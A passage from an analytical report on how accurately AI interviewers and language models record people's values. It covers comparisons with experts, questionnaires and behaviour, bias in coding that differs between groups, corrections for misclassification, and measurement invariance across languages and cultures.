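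Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found similar faults in a small study, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*. They supplied GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with interviews of 19 staff members from after-school programmes, had the models answer a questionnaire about motives for exercise, and compared those answers with the staff's own. The models reproduced the overall pattern, but their answers varied too little from person to person and did not capture how the questions relate to each other. An interview's relevance mattered more than its length.

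### Six experts and twelve interviews from China

Experts who read an interview may notice values that the person never names. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews in which people in China talked about their hopes, their anxieties and their families' problems. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently identified each person's most prominent values. The researchers grouped their answers into Schwartz's ten original values and took the three with the most votes as the standard for each interview. Four language models then tried to name the same three from an English translation.

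The six experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which means they disagreed 61% as much as they would have by chance. Their majority judgment is probably a much better standard than any one expert's. If 0.389 is treated as the average correlation between two experts, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the six together a reliability of about 0.79. But taking the majority only reduces errors that the experts don't share. If all six misunderstood how Chinese families talk about money, the majority judgment would be wrong too.

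The best model was the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Averaged over eight ways of presenting the task, its lists shared about 57% of their values with the majority's, or 1.7 out of three. Two random lists of three from ten values would share 0.9 on average. Kostina and colleagues conclude that the models were nearly as good as individual experts at naming the right set of values, but worse at putting them in order. This is a serious weakness under Schwartz's theory, in which the order of priority matters most.

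Taking a vote among three models improved the overlap by 8 to 10 percentage points. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and were small enough for the researchers to run on their own servers, so current models may do better.

Qwen3's answers agreed across different prompts (alpha of 0.548) more than the experts agreed with each other. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and all four models named security much more often than the experts did.

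The topics of the interviews may partly explain the excess of security. Someone who talks about money for an hour may value security highly, or may just not have enough money. If models take the amount of talk about a subject as a sign of its importance, they will record too much security in interviews about a family's worries. The model in the study by Yun and colleagues made the opposite mistake with the man who had never mentioned his country's stability.

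### Transcripts from human interviewers

Another approach is to ask whether an AI learns as much from people as a human interviewer would. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, built an interviewer on GPT-4o and asked sociology PhD students to grade its work from 1 (the worst human expert) to 5 (the best), with 3 for an average expert. The students compared the first 20 transcripts, which covered seven topics including what makes life meaningful, with what they imagined an expert would achieve using the same text chat. The average grade was 2.95, and no transcript received a 5.

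In the summer of 2025, Geiecke and Jaravel added four human interviewers who were finishing or had recently finished a PhD. The graders knew there were four kinds of interview but not which kind they were reading. They graded each transcript twice, once against experts using text chat and once against experts meeting the person face to face.

| Interview | Grade against experts using text chat | Grade against experts face to face |
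|---|---|---|
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between the AI's spoken interviews and the humans' typed ones is large in both columns, but it may be due as much to speaking versus typing as to AI versus human interviewers. The graders also differed in their standards. In the first test, the two grades for the same transcript correlated at only 0.41.

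The same researchers ran a larger study in August 2024 on what gives people's lives meaning. They randomly assigned 466 Americans either to an AI interview or to writing their answers in text boxes. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the text boxes. Two sociologists then compared 20 pairs of responses, with long interviews matched to long written answers. In 30 of their 40 judgements, the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person, and in one the written answer did. Because the interviews were much longer, this does not show how much the follow-up questions helped beyond getting people to write more.

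The results also depended on the method. Work was a major source of meaning in 31% of the interviews but only 22% of the written answers. The groups differed only by chance, so the interview probably caused most of the difference. The follow-up questions may have reminded people of something important they would otherwise have left out, or people who faced up to 30 questions about meaning may have kept adding things until they mentioned work. Without another measure to compare against, it's impossible to tell which percentage is more accurate.

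GPT-4o produced these percentages by reading each transcript and deciding whether a topic was a major source of meaning. Its decisions correlated with those of two research assistants at 0.63 on average, while the assistants' decisions correlated with each other at 0.75. People also named sources of meaning that a closed survey might have missed, such as caring for pets, which was as common as religion (17% each).

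Other comparisons are smaller. In an earlier study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer, who asked the same questions about politics, and found that the two produced data of comparable quality. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that this study had only 11 interviews and that participants found the AI less interesting and less satisfying. The human interviewers in that study were also students, and those in the comparison by Guven and colleagues had some training but were not experts either.

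Evidence comparing AI interviewers with experts is less favourable, but accounts of it differ. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuevas and colleagues as evidence that AI interviews produce less rich data than expert ones. Geiecke and Jaravel describe the same study as comparing an AI interviewer with a program that asked everyone identical follow-up questions. In their account, participants were more satisfied with the AI but gave no richer answers. If their account is right, the problem is more basic, because adapting follow-up questions is the main reason to use a language model as an interviewer.

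*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) argues that the field lacks validated measures of interview quality, and uses 343 transcripts from 14 research projects to find which features of an answer are associated with overall quality. But even an excellent transcript can lead to a bad record if the card leaves out much of what the person said, as the "Religious Adherence" card did.

A more informative comparison is how useful the results of human and AI interviews are to researchers. Park and colleagues tested this in a pilot where human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. The AI interviewer's transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those from trained human interviewers. AI interviews are also cheaper, costing roughly a fifth as much as human ones in market research, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*.

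### What people go on to do

If someone holds a value, it should make some difference to their behaviour, but behaviour is a difficult test of whether their values card is accurate. A father who values patience may still shout at his children at bedtime, so one bad evening doesn't show that his card is wrong. Nor does a correct prediction from the card show that it is right, since anyone who knows he has three small children might have predicted the same thing.

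The economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland provided early evidence that AI interviews can predict later choices. In work from 2023 and 2024, their AI interviewer asked people why they did or did not own stocks. Many thought of investing as picking good stocks and avoiding bad ones, so they believed it requires extensive knowledge and experience. Geiecke and Jaravel report that people's answers predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later (Wuttke and colleagues give the interval as six months). But the interviews were about beliefs and obstacles, and someone's reason for avoiding the stock market may have little to do with what they value.

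*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked at values directly, though without an interview. The researchers analysed answers from 47 Americans who completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then chose what to do in more than 100 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Language models had written four possible actions for each dilemma, each expressing a different value. The correlation between the values people reported and those expressed in their choices was 0.41, which Huang and colleagues describe as a gap between knowing and acting.

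The correlation of 0.41 is weak evidence about individuals because it appears to compare the group's average questionnaire profile with its average profile of choices. Each profile has only ten numbers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The choices were also unreliable. When people saw a dilemma again with its options in a different order, they picked the same action only 69% of the time.

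The options can also differ in how sensible they are as advice, so a choice may not reflect a participant's values. In one dilemma, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house. One option is to propose a meeting about their agreement on new partners. Another is to remind the other parent of "the family traditions and values you both agreed to uphold". Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still choose the meeting because it is better advice. Across all the dilemmas, the participants' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models, which suggests that the choices depended heavily on which advice sounded sensible.

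Park and colleagues had a stricter test, because their participants also played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions were from people's choices on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-hour interviews did not improve the predictions. The average error was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice in each game. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

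One explanation is that people describe themselves as more or less generous than they turn out to be when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what values people express but not how those values affect behaviour under particular incentives. The error may also come from the model, which predicted that people would act more like rational players maximising their earnings than they did, even when it was given the interviews. The transcripts may have contained evidence about generosity that the model failed to use.

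### Where the yardsticks agree

The clearest agreement is between different questionnaires. The interviews that helped Claude Opus 5.5 predict people's attitudes also helped it predict their personality scores, raising the correlation from 0.73 with demographics to 0.83 with the interview. The economic games did not agree with either. Some of the agreement between interviews and questionnaires is expected because both record what people say about themselves, so someone who likes to appear generous can do so in both.

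Models are better at identifying the broad outline of a person's values than the order and strength of those values, whether they are checked against questionnaires or expert judgement. The model that read a month of chats was usually within a point of people's own ratings but seldom matched them exactly, and the models that read the Chinese interviews identified more of the right values than they ranked correctly. An unranked list of what matters to someone is therefore more trustworthy than a ranking.

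The most favourable results come from comparisons with human interviewers, but these mostly measure the quality of the conversation. The results for accuracy are more modest. The two findings are compatible, because an AI can conduct a good interview that a model then misinterprets.

These studies used different people, models and kinds of record, so their measures of accuracy may give different results for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a better test, measuring several qualities in the same people by several methods. For values, researchers could score tradition and achievement from an AI interview, a questionnaire and a diary of actual decisions. If the scores are accurate, people's tradition scores from the interview should correlate with their tradition scores from the diary. If they correlate more strongly with achievement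 scores from the same interview, the scores mostly reflect how people talk to an interviewer.

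## Whether the interview works equally well for different groups

An AI interviewer that records 70% of people's values correctly overall might record 80% correctly in one group and 60% in another. The average doesn't show this difference, and any comparison between the two groups will be wrong. This problem is called differential error, which means that measurement error differs in size or direction between groups.

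Errors distort a comparison less when they affect both groups equally than when they differ between groups. If a coder misses a value equally often in both groups, a real difference looks smaller than it is, but the misses don't create a false one. Random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample, but differential error, which differs systematically between groups, does not, so interviewing more people only makes a false difference look more certain.

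### A difference that does not exist

Suppose researchers interview 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 40% of each group value respect for elders. A language model codes the transcripts. It never records the value in someone who lacks it, but it misses the value more often in group B than in group A, perhaps because people in group B express it through proverbs the model doesn't recognise.

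| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who hold the value | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them the model detects | 80% | 60% |
| People the model records as holding it | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Recorded share of the group | 32% | 24% |

The researchers would report a difference of 8 percentage points, and with samples this large nobody would attribute it to chance. The same error can also hide a real difference. If 53% of group B held the value, the measured rate would be 32% in both groups.

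The model in this example is correct for 88% of the 20,000 people, which most researchers would consider good. But *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that coding errors can bias results even when accuracy and agreement between coders are high.

Assigning people to the wrong group causes a different problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines software that predicts people's demographic group from their names. Each predicted group then contains some members of the others, which usually makes the groups look more alike than they are. With more than two groups, or when a model leaves some names unclassified, the error can make differences look either smaller or larger. Researchers who interview people can avoid this by asking them which group they belong to.

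### Correcting the recorded shares

The correction uses two properties of the coder. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of people with the value whom the coder records as having it. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of people without the value whom the coder records as lacking it. If p is the true share of a group and q is the recorded share, then:

q = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp)

The first term covers the people whose value the coder finds, and the second covers the people it credits with the value by mistake. Solving for p gives:

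p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, specificity is 1, so the true shares are 0.32 / 0.80 and 0.24 / 0.60, both equal to 0.40. Each group needs its own figures, because using the average sensitivity of 70% for both would give 46% and 34%, widening the false difference from 8 points to 11.

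To estimate these figures, researchers need trusted people to code a random sample of transcripts from each group. A sample of only 100 transcripts from group B would include about 40 from people with the value, so the estimate of sensitivity would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 32 to 54%. Narrowing that range to about 5 points either way would take roughly 400 transcripts per group, and the human codes for that many transcripts would give an equally precise answer on their own.

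Researchers with such a sample do better to check how often human coders find the value in transcripts where the model did not. In group B, this would happen in 1,600 of 7,600 transcripts, or 21%. Adding those 1,600 people to the 2,400 the model detected gives the correct total of 4,000. With 400 human-coded transcripts, this method would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

Both corrections fix only the model's coding mistakes. If someone never mentions a value, a human coder won't find it in the transcript either. Suppose 90% of the people with the value mention it in group A and the model detects 89% of those, while 75% mention it in group B and the model detects 80% of those. The overall detection rates are then about 80% and 60%, as before. Correcting only the coding mistakes gives estimates of 36% and 30%, so most of the false difference remains. Differences between groups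 can arise at any point from the start of the interview to the coding, and checking only the coding misses those that arise earlier.

### Who starts and who finishes

AI interview studies can lose many of their participants. The German migration study by Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a free choice between the two, but only 571 (55%) ended up in the final analysis. Of the 346 people given a choice, 249 (72%) preferred to type.

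The study lost about a quarter of its participants because the researchers could not match their interviews to their surveys. Participants had to copy a code into the interview window, a step the team says future studies should automate. Others stopped early, mostly people assigned to speak rather than type. After both kinds of loss, the analysis included 57% of the people assigned to type and 52% of those assigned to speak.

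Among the people the researchers excluded, 31% reported major problems starting the interview, compared with 1% of those they kept. Problems giving answers were also more common in spoken interviews, where 44% of people had at least minor ones, compared with 21% in typed interviews. The favourable ratings of the interviewer therefore come mainly from people for whom the technology worked.

If older people, or people with cheap phones, have more of these problems, the final sample will contain too few of them. Wuttke and colleagues report no breakdown by age, education or migration background, though migration background would be especially useful in a study about migration. They did ask people what device they were using and whether they find new technology difficult, and they have released their data, so other researchers could check part of this. The participants came from online survey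 panels, and Wuttke and colleagues expect such people to be more comfortable with new interfaces than the general population. Differences in who finishes may well be larger outside these panels, aside from any differences in who is invited.

### How much people say

People who spoke produced an average of 609 words, about twice as many as people who typed (300). Typed answers got shorter as the conversation went on, from an average of about 52 words at the third turn to 16 at the tenth, while spoken answers stayed at roughly 42.

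Wuttke and colleagues also describe typed answers as denser and more elaborate than spoken ones. Median sentence length was 19 words in typing and 17 in speech. The averages differ more, at 29 and 18, mostly because a few people typed very long sentences. The spoken and typed interviews used different models and interfaces, and the researchers caution that the results compare two whole systems, not just speaking with typing.

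They recommend letting people choose whether to speak or type, because many disliked being made to speak, while those who chose to speak were especially positive about the interview. But this choice makes groups harder to compare. If older people mostly chose to speak and younger people mostly chose to type, the older group would produce twice as many words and have more chances to mention any given value, which would look like an effect of age. Researchers could let most participants choose and randomly assign the rest of each group to speak or type, which would show how much of a difference comes from the mode.

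Groups may also differ in what they are willing to tell a machine. In Nesta's trials, people who distrust AI seemed to keep their answers short, and distrust probably varies between groups. Wuttke and colleagues asked participants how far their answers to the AI reflected their honest thoughts. They had planned to compare these ratings between spoken and typed interviews but left the analysis to others. Comparing them by age or education would be just as easy, though people who held back in the interview may not admit it afterwards.

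### Who gets a useful follow-up question

An AI interviewer's instructions can disadvantage slow speakers and writers without mentioning them. Under one version of the German instructions, the interviewer had to keep the conversation within ten minutes. At the average typing rate of 21 words a minute, a participant could write about 210 words in that time. Someone who types half as fast could write only about 105, which would give the interviewer half as much to ask about.

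In spoken interviews, the software has to estimate when a person has finished speaking. During pre-tests, some participants complained that the interviewer cut in while they were still thinking. The team changed the timing, and most people in the main study thought it was about right, but it may not suit people who stammer or who are speaking a second language.

The interviewer also has to judge whether an answer is good enough to move on. *What Makes a Good Response?*, by Ivey, Field and Xiao, offers some evidence about how models make such judgements. Models and trained people rated 100 interview excerpts on eight qualities, such as how specific an answer was and whether it showed why something mattered to the person. On average, GPT-5.4's ratings agreed with the median human rating about as well as the human raters agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.70).

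The researchers then examined the five largest disagreements for each quality, 40 cases in all. In 10, the participant gave a short answer, such as "No. Not really", which the model rated lower than people did on most qualities. In 19, the participant used language specific to a culture or setting without explaining it. US Marines, for example, referred to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war).

These are the worst cases, and the study does not report how common short answers or unexplained terms were among the other excerpts. If half of all the excerpts contained such terms, finding them in 19 out of 40 would be expected. The interviewers were also human, and the model only rated the answers afterwards. Still, the result suggests that an AI interviewer might ask worse follow-up questions of people who answer briefly or who talk as they would to someone who shares their background.

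The main result from Ivey and colleagues suggests that short or unclear answers can still be useful. They estimated how much each answer had contributed to the published findings of the original research. Relevance to the research question was the best predictor, and whether the answer showed what something meant to the person was a considerably weaker second. Length mattered very little, and clarity did not matter at all. The same model rated both the answers and their contribution, which may have inflated some of these links. But fluency is probably a poor guide to which remarks an interviewer should pursue, and an interviewer that relies on it will favour people who are used to explaining themselves to strangers.

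### Similar scores, different reasons

Wuttke and colleagues compared groups of voters. On a scale from 1 (make immigration easier) to 11 (restrict it), supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the market-liberal FDP about 6.6. Their reasoning differed more than these scores suggest. Social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters did. Half of the FDP supporters began with the labour market.

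The contrast was greater between supporters of Die Linke, a left-wing party, and those of the far-right AfD. Humanitarian concerns accounted for 12% of the coded remarks by Die Linke supporters and 1% of those by AfD supporters. Explanations of causes made up 21% of Die Linke supporters' arguments and 12% of AfD supporters' arguments. Supporters of every party mostly made claims and judgements and rarely cited evidence. Wuttke and colleagues present these results as an illustration of the method, not as an estimate for German voters.

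A language model split the transcripts into 16,034 pieces and suggested a topic for each, and then two researchers checked samples of its work. One researcher agreed with the model's topics 83% of the time, but could see its suggestions, which makes agreement easier. The paper also does not report agreement separately for each party. If AfD supporters express concern for refugees in words that the model files under border control, part of the contrast between 12% and 1% would be differential error. A gap that wide is much more likely to reflect a real difference, but the smaller gaps need a check of agreement by party.

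### Refugees and their neighbours in Bangladesh

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) directly tested whether coding errors depend on who is speaking. It used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshi residents told human interviewers about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists coded 789 of these by hand. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 then coded English translations, using detailed instructions and worked examples.

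GPT-3.5's decisions matched the sociologists' 91% of the time, but it overcounted most themes, some much more than others. Secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's. Yun and colleagues similarly found that Claude underestimated how much people value tradition.

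Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were related to the parents' refugee status, age, sex, education, income and other circumstances. They were for many of the 19 themes, and this changed the conclusions a researcher would draw. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than locals to have low educational ambitions for their children. GPT-3.5's coding did not show that difference. It suggested instead that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

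A small statistical model trained on the sociologists' codes did much better. It agreed with those codes 97% of the time, and its errors were related to the parents' characteristics for only one theme. Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers need expert codes anyway to find out whether a language model is biased, so they may as well use those codes to train their own model. This is a strong argument for a study with fixed themes, but it is harder to apply to values cards, which have no fixed list of values to train on.

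The language models in this study are several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Ashwin and colleagues suspect the problem will persist anyway. Even if average accuracy improves, the remaining errors could still fall mostly on one group.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares a model's labels for pieces of text with individual people's labels to test whether the model disagrees more with some groups than with others. None of the 21 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was in one of the three datasets, where the model disagreed with Black participants 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23 to 30% of the time. The study measures agreement with participants' judgements of other people's words, so it doesn't show whether a model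 would understand some groups better than others in an interview.

### Indirect evidence from hiring and school counselling

Researchers have studied how language models treat different speakers in job interviews and school counselling. This evidence is indirect because the models were rating candidates or recommending courses, not recording what people value.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) took 100 job interview questions and gave each one two answers with the same content, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". On a five-point scale, seven models rated the confident answers 3.28 on average and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower.

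Penalizing hedged answers could put women at a slight disadvantage, because they hedge a little more than men. Research cited by Kharchenko and colleagues found that women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. That difference is far smaller than the one between the two sets of answers, so the effect on women's average score would be much smaller too. In an interview about values, the greater risk is to individuals. Someone who says "I suppose I'd want her to feel she could say no" may be stating a conviction as firmly as they ever do, and a model that treats "I suppose" as doubt could leave it off the card.

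In *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored anonymous transcripts of practice job interviews with 99 people from India and 95 from Britain and Ireland. The Indian transcripts got lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. After the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and vocabulary, the British and Irish transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling on a five-point scale.

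This may not be bias, because the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group was 30 or older and probably had more work to talk about. The study had no separate measure of how good the answers were. Its other experiment is more informative because it changed only the names in 50 Indian transcripts, to suggest a different gender, region or caste, and this made no reliable difference to GPT-4o's scores. If models treat these speakers differently, they seem to respond to how people talk, so removing names from transcripts would not prevent it.

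*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study to interviews because it varied how much the models knew about a person. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5, answered questions about invented school students on a four-point scale. The descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male". The label moved the ratings by an average of 0.19 points when the descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when they included concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

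Social class had the largest effect. Given only the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's, and affluent students' 0.39 points higher. Some differences were not what one would expect from human prejudice. Black female students, for example, got more ambitious college recommendations than the unlabelled student. Researchers therefore can't assume which way a model will err for a given group.

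If a participant says little, the model writing their values card may fill the gaps with values it associates with their group. The card would then describe the group more than the person, and nobody would notice because it would look as complete as any other. Asking quiet participants a few more questions and letting the model mark values as unknown would help more than hiding their class or ethnicity from the model, since they may reveal these in conversation anyway.

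### Dialect, literacy, disability, age and class

None of these studies gave people who differ in dialect, literacy, disability, age or class an AI interview about their values and then checked the records against a separate standard. For each characteristic, the closest evidence covers only one step of this process or a related task.

| Characteristic | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
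| Dialect | Speech recognition made more errors for Black than for white Americans in 2020 | Whether current systems do, and whether the errors reach the card |
| Literacy | Ashwin and colleagues included education when they tested coding errors | Whether people who find writing hard give up on typed interviews |
| Disability | None in these studies | Whether speech impairments, screen readers or fatigue affect the record |
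| Age | Ashwin and colleagues also included age | Whether older people drop out more or choose a different mode |
| Class | Adamczyk and colleagues tested explicit labels | Whether a model infers class from speech and fills in values to match |

The figures for dialect come from *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through five commercial speech recognition systems. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then. When Rao and colleagues checked 30% of their transcripts by hand, most of the errors were in names. But if a voice model mishears one participant more than another, it will also ask that participant worse questions, and correcting the transcript can't recover answers to questions the model never asked.

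A direct test of the card-writing step would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take transcripts whose values human readers agree on, then ask people from different backgrounds to retell the same answers in their own words. If the model writes different cards for the two versions, the difference must come from how people expressed themselves, because the content is the same. Kharchenko and colleagues used the same principle to study hedging.

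Testing the whole interview is harder because it would require recruiting enough people from each group, randomly assigning them to speak or type, counting everyone who starts, and comparing the finished records with something other than the transcript, such as a conversation with a skilled human interviewer from the same community. At least some of the coders for the comparison sample should also come from that community. If outside coders miss the same proverbs as the model, its sensitivity will look equally high in both groups.

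## Whether values can be compared across languages and cultures

If Ana lived in Seoul, an AI interviewer would ask her about homework in Korean, and her word for finishing things might have no exact English equivalent. Before concluding that Koreans value perseverance more than Americans do, researchers would have to show that the difference in answers didn't come from the wording. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with questionnaires. Scores from different groups are comparable only under *measurement invariance*, which means the instrument works the same way in each group.

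### How a translation can create a national difference

The usual model treats a person's answer to a question as the sum of three parts:

answer = τ + λ · η + ε

Here η is how much the person cares about the underlying value. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one point. The intercept τ is the predicted answer when η is zero, and ε is random error.

Suppose people in countries A and B care equally about tradition, averaging 5 on an underlying scale from 0 to 10. They rate from 1 to 6 how well the description "She follows her family's customs" fits them. The loading is 0.4 in both countries. The intercept in A is 1.5, so the average answer there is 1.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5. The translator in B chose a word for "customs" that also covers good manners, which nearly everyone approves of. This raises the intercept to 1.9 and the average answer to 3.9. A researcher who assumes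 equal intercepts would divide the difference of 0.4 by the loading and conclude that people in B value tradition one point more.

Unequal loadings can instead make a value's effects look different across cultures when they are the same. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* compares unequal loadings to different units of measurement and says they can arise when a concept has another meaning in one culture or when the translation is poor. If the loading for tradition were 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, a one-point difference in people's answers would represent twice as large a difference in how much they value tradition in B. Tradition would then seem to affect voting twice as strongly in B, even if its real effect was the same in both.

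Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels of invariance:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | The structure of the values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
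| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

To test for these levels, researchers fit the model to all groups at once, set first the loadings and then the intercepts equal across groups, and check whether the fit gets much worse. This can expose the bad translation of "customs", because people in B would rate that description higher than expected from their other answers about tradition. But if people in B agree more readily with every description of tradition, no single question stands out, and their readiness to agree would look like a real difference in the value.

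### Schwartz's questionnaire in 49 groups

Schwartz's questionnaire usually passes the first two levels and fails the third. According to Cieciuch and colleagues, early tests used a 21-question version from the European Social Survey, and researchers could tell only seven of the ten original values apart. These seven had equal loadings but unequal intercepts. A longer version did better in eight countries, where 10 of the 19 values reached scalar invariance. All 19 passed when Cieciuch and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a looser test that allowed small differences between countries, though they had expected this test to be easier to pass. The samples were volunteers, with an average age of 19 in New Zealand and 42 in Finland.

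The largest test of the current questionnaire is Schwartz and Cieciuch's study of 49 groups, which used 32 language versions. They found the same structure and similar loadings across groups for most values. Achievement and the two kinds of power came close only after the researchers adjusted the model. Scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts across groups, failed throughout. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered a standard index of fit by 0.07 to 0.12, and the usual limit is 0.01. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore declined to publish national norms, which they thought would be misleading.

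They do hold that equal loadings are enough to compare hierarchies, the order in which each group ranks the values. Based on the formula, this seems to need a further assumption. If people in one country rate everything higher, researchers can subtract each person's average rating and the order stays the same. But if only the descriptions of tradition sound more appealing in one country's language, tradition will move up that country's order even though nobody there values it more.

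Such errors should not change the order of values whose ratings are far apart. In the typical group, people rated caring for those close to them highest and power over others lowest, with a gap of more than two points on the six-point scale. Caring and being dependable were less than a tenth of a point apart, so a slightly warmer translation could reverse their order.

### The World Values Survey and the dispute over strict tests

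Since the 1980s, the World Values Survey has asked people in about a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and many other topics. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used it to place countries on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's claim that these dimensions explain 71% of cross-cultural variation. That figure describes differences between national averages, not between people within a country.

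Formal tests have cast doubt on these comparisons. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which compares political attitudes in 155 countries, reviews tests that rejected scalar invariance for several of the survey's scales. According to one test, the survey's value orientations are comparable only among a small set of rich democracies. The choice of survey also matters. Two survey programmes placed the same country's population up to 1.04 standard deviations apart, while consecutive waves of one programme that repeated its questions differed by 0.02 to 0.13 on average. Comparing a maximum with averages exaggerates the contrast, but a gap of a whole standard deviation is too large to ignore.

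Christian Welzel, who has helped to run the World Values Survey, and colleagues reply in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes* that failing these tests proves little. They attribute the failures partly to arithmetic. Where nearly everyone says that God is very important, answers hardly vary, so the statistics must differ from those in a country where people disagree, even if everyone understands the question in the same way. They also find that countries' scores relate to other variables as theory predicts, despite failing the tests.

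*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is over whether a value score is just the sum of its components, like the price of a basket of goods, or a sign of something else, like a fever. Invariance tests are based on the second view. According to the paper, Welzel and colleagues adopt the first without enough theoretical support.

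Kusano and colleagues (2025) take the criticism further in *The mismeasure of culture*. They trace invariance testing to worries about fairness when schools and employers select individuals, and argue that it rarely suits comparisons of whole societies. They prefer to check whether national scores relate to outside measures as theory predicts. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions whether correlations with outside indices can show that scores are comparable. This doubt seems justified, because if people in richer countries avoid the ends of rating scales, their scores will correlate with wealth, and with everything that accompanies it, for a reason unrelated to their values.

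*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. This is sensible for a rough picture of how countries differ, but riskier for rankings, because small changes in method can reorder countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalyzed trust in scientists across 68 countries and regions and found that some positions in the ranking depended on how researchers calculated the scores. Fairness to individuals also matters if a record of someone's values is meant to give that person a say in how an AI system behaves.

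### When there are no questions to compare

An open interview has no fixed list of questions whose intercepts researchers could test. Four conditions have to hold instead.

To compare values across languages, researchers need people to understand the opening question in the same way. A question about what makes life "meaningful" may sound religious in one language and like a question about job satisfaction in another. The interviewer must also probe equally in every language. As in comparisons within one country, coders must be equally likely to identify a value in each group when it is present, but here they may be reading different languages. The categories must also fit the answers from every group. If researchers take their categories from American transcripts, they may split a Korean idea across three headings or leave it out.

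Unequal probing and coding are much like unequal intercepts, because they change how often a value is recorded without changing how much people care about it. A badly chosen category is closer to a failure of structure. Questionnaires allow a partial test for these faults, but researchers using interviews can detect them only if they plan a comparison beforehand.

### What makes life meaningful in 17 economies

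The best large example predates AI interviewers. For *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, Silver, van Kessel and colleagues (2021) asked 18,850 adults in 17 rich economies in early 2021 what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives. People answered in their own words, and coders for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, sorted the answers into topics. Family came first in 14 of the 17 places. The exceptions were Spain, where health came first, Taiwan, where society and institutions did, and South Korea, where material well-being did.

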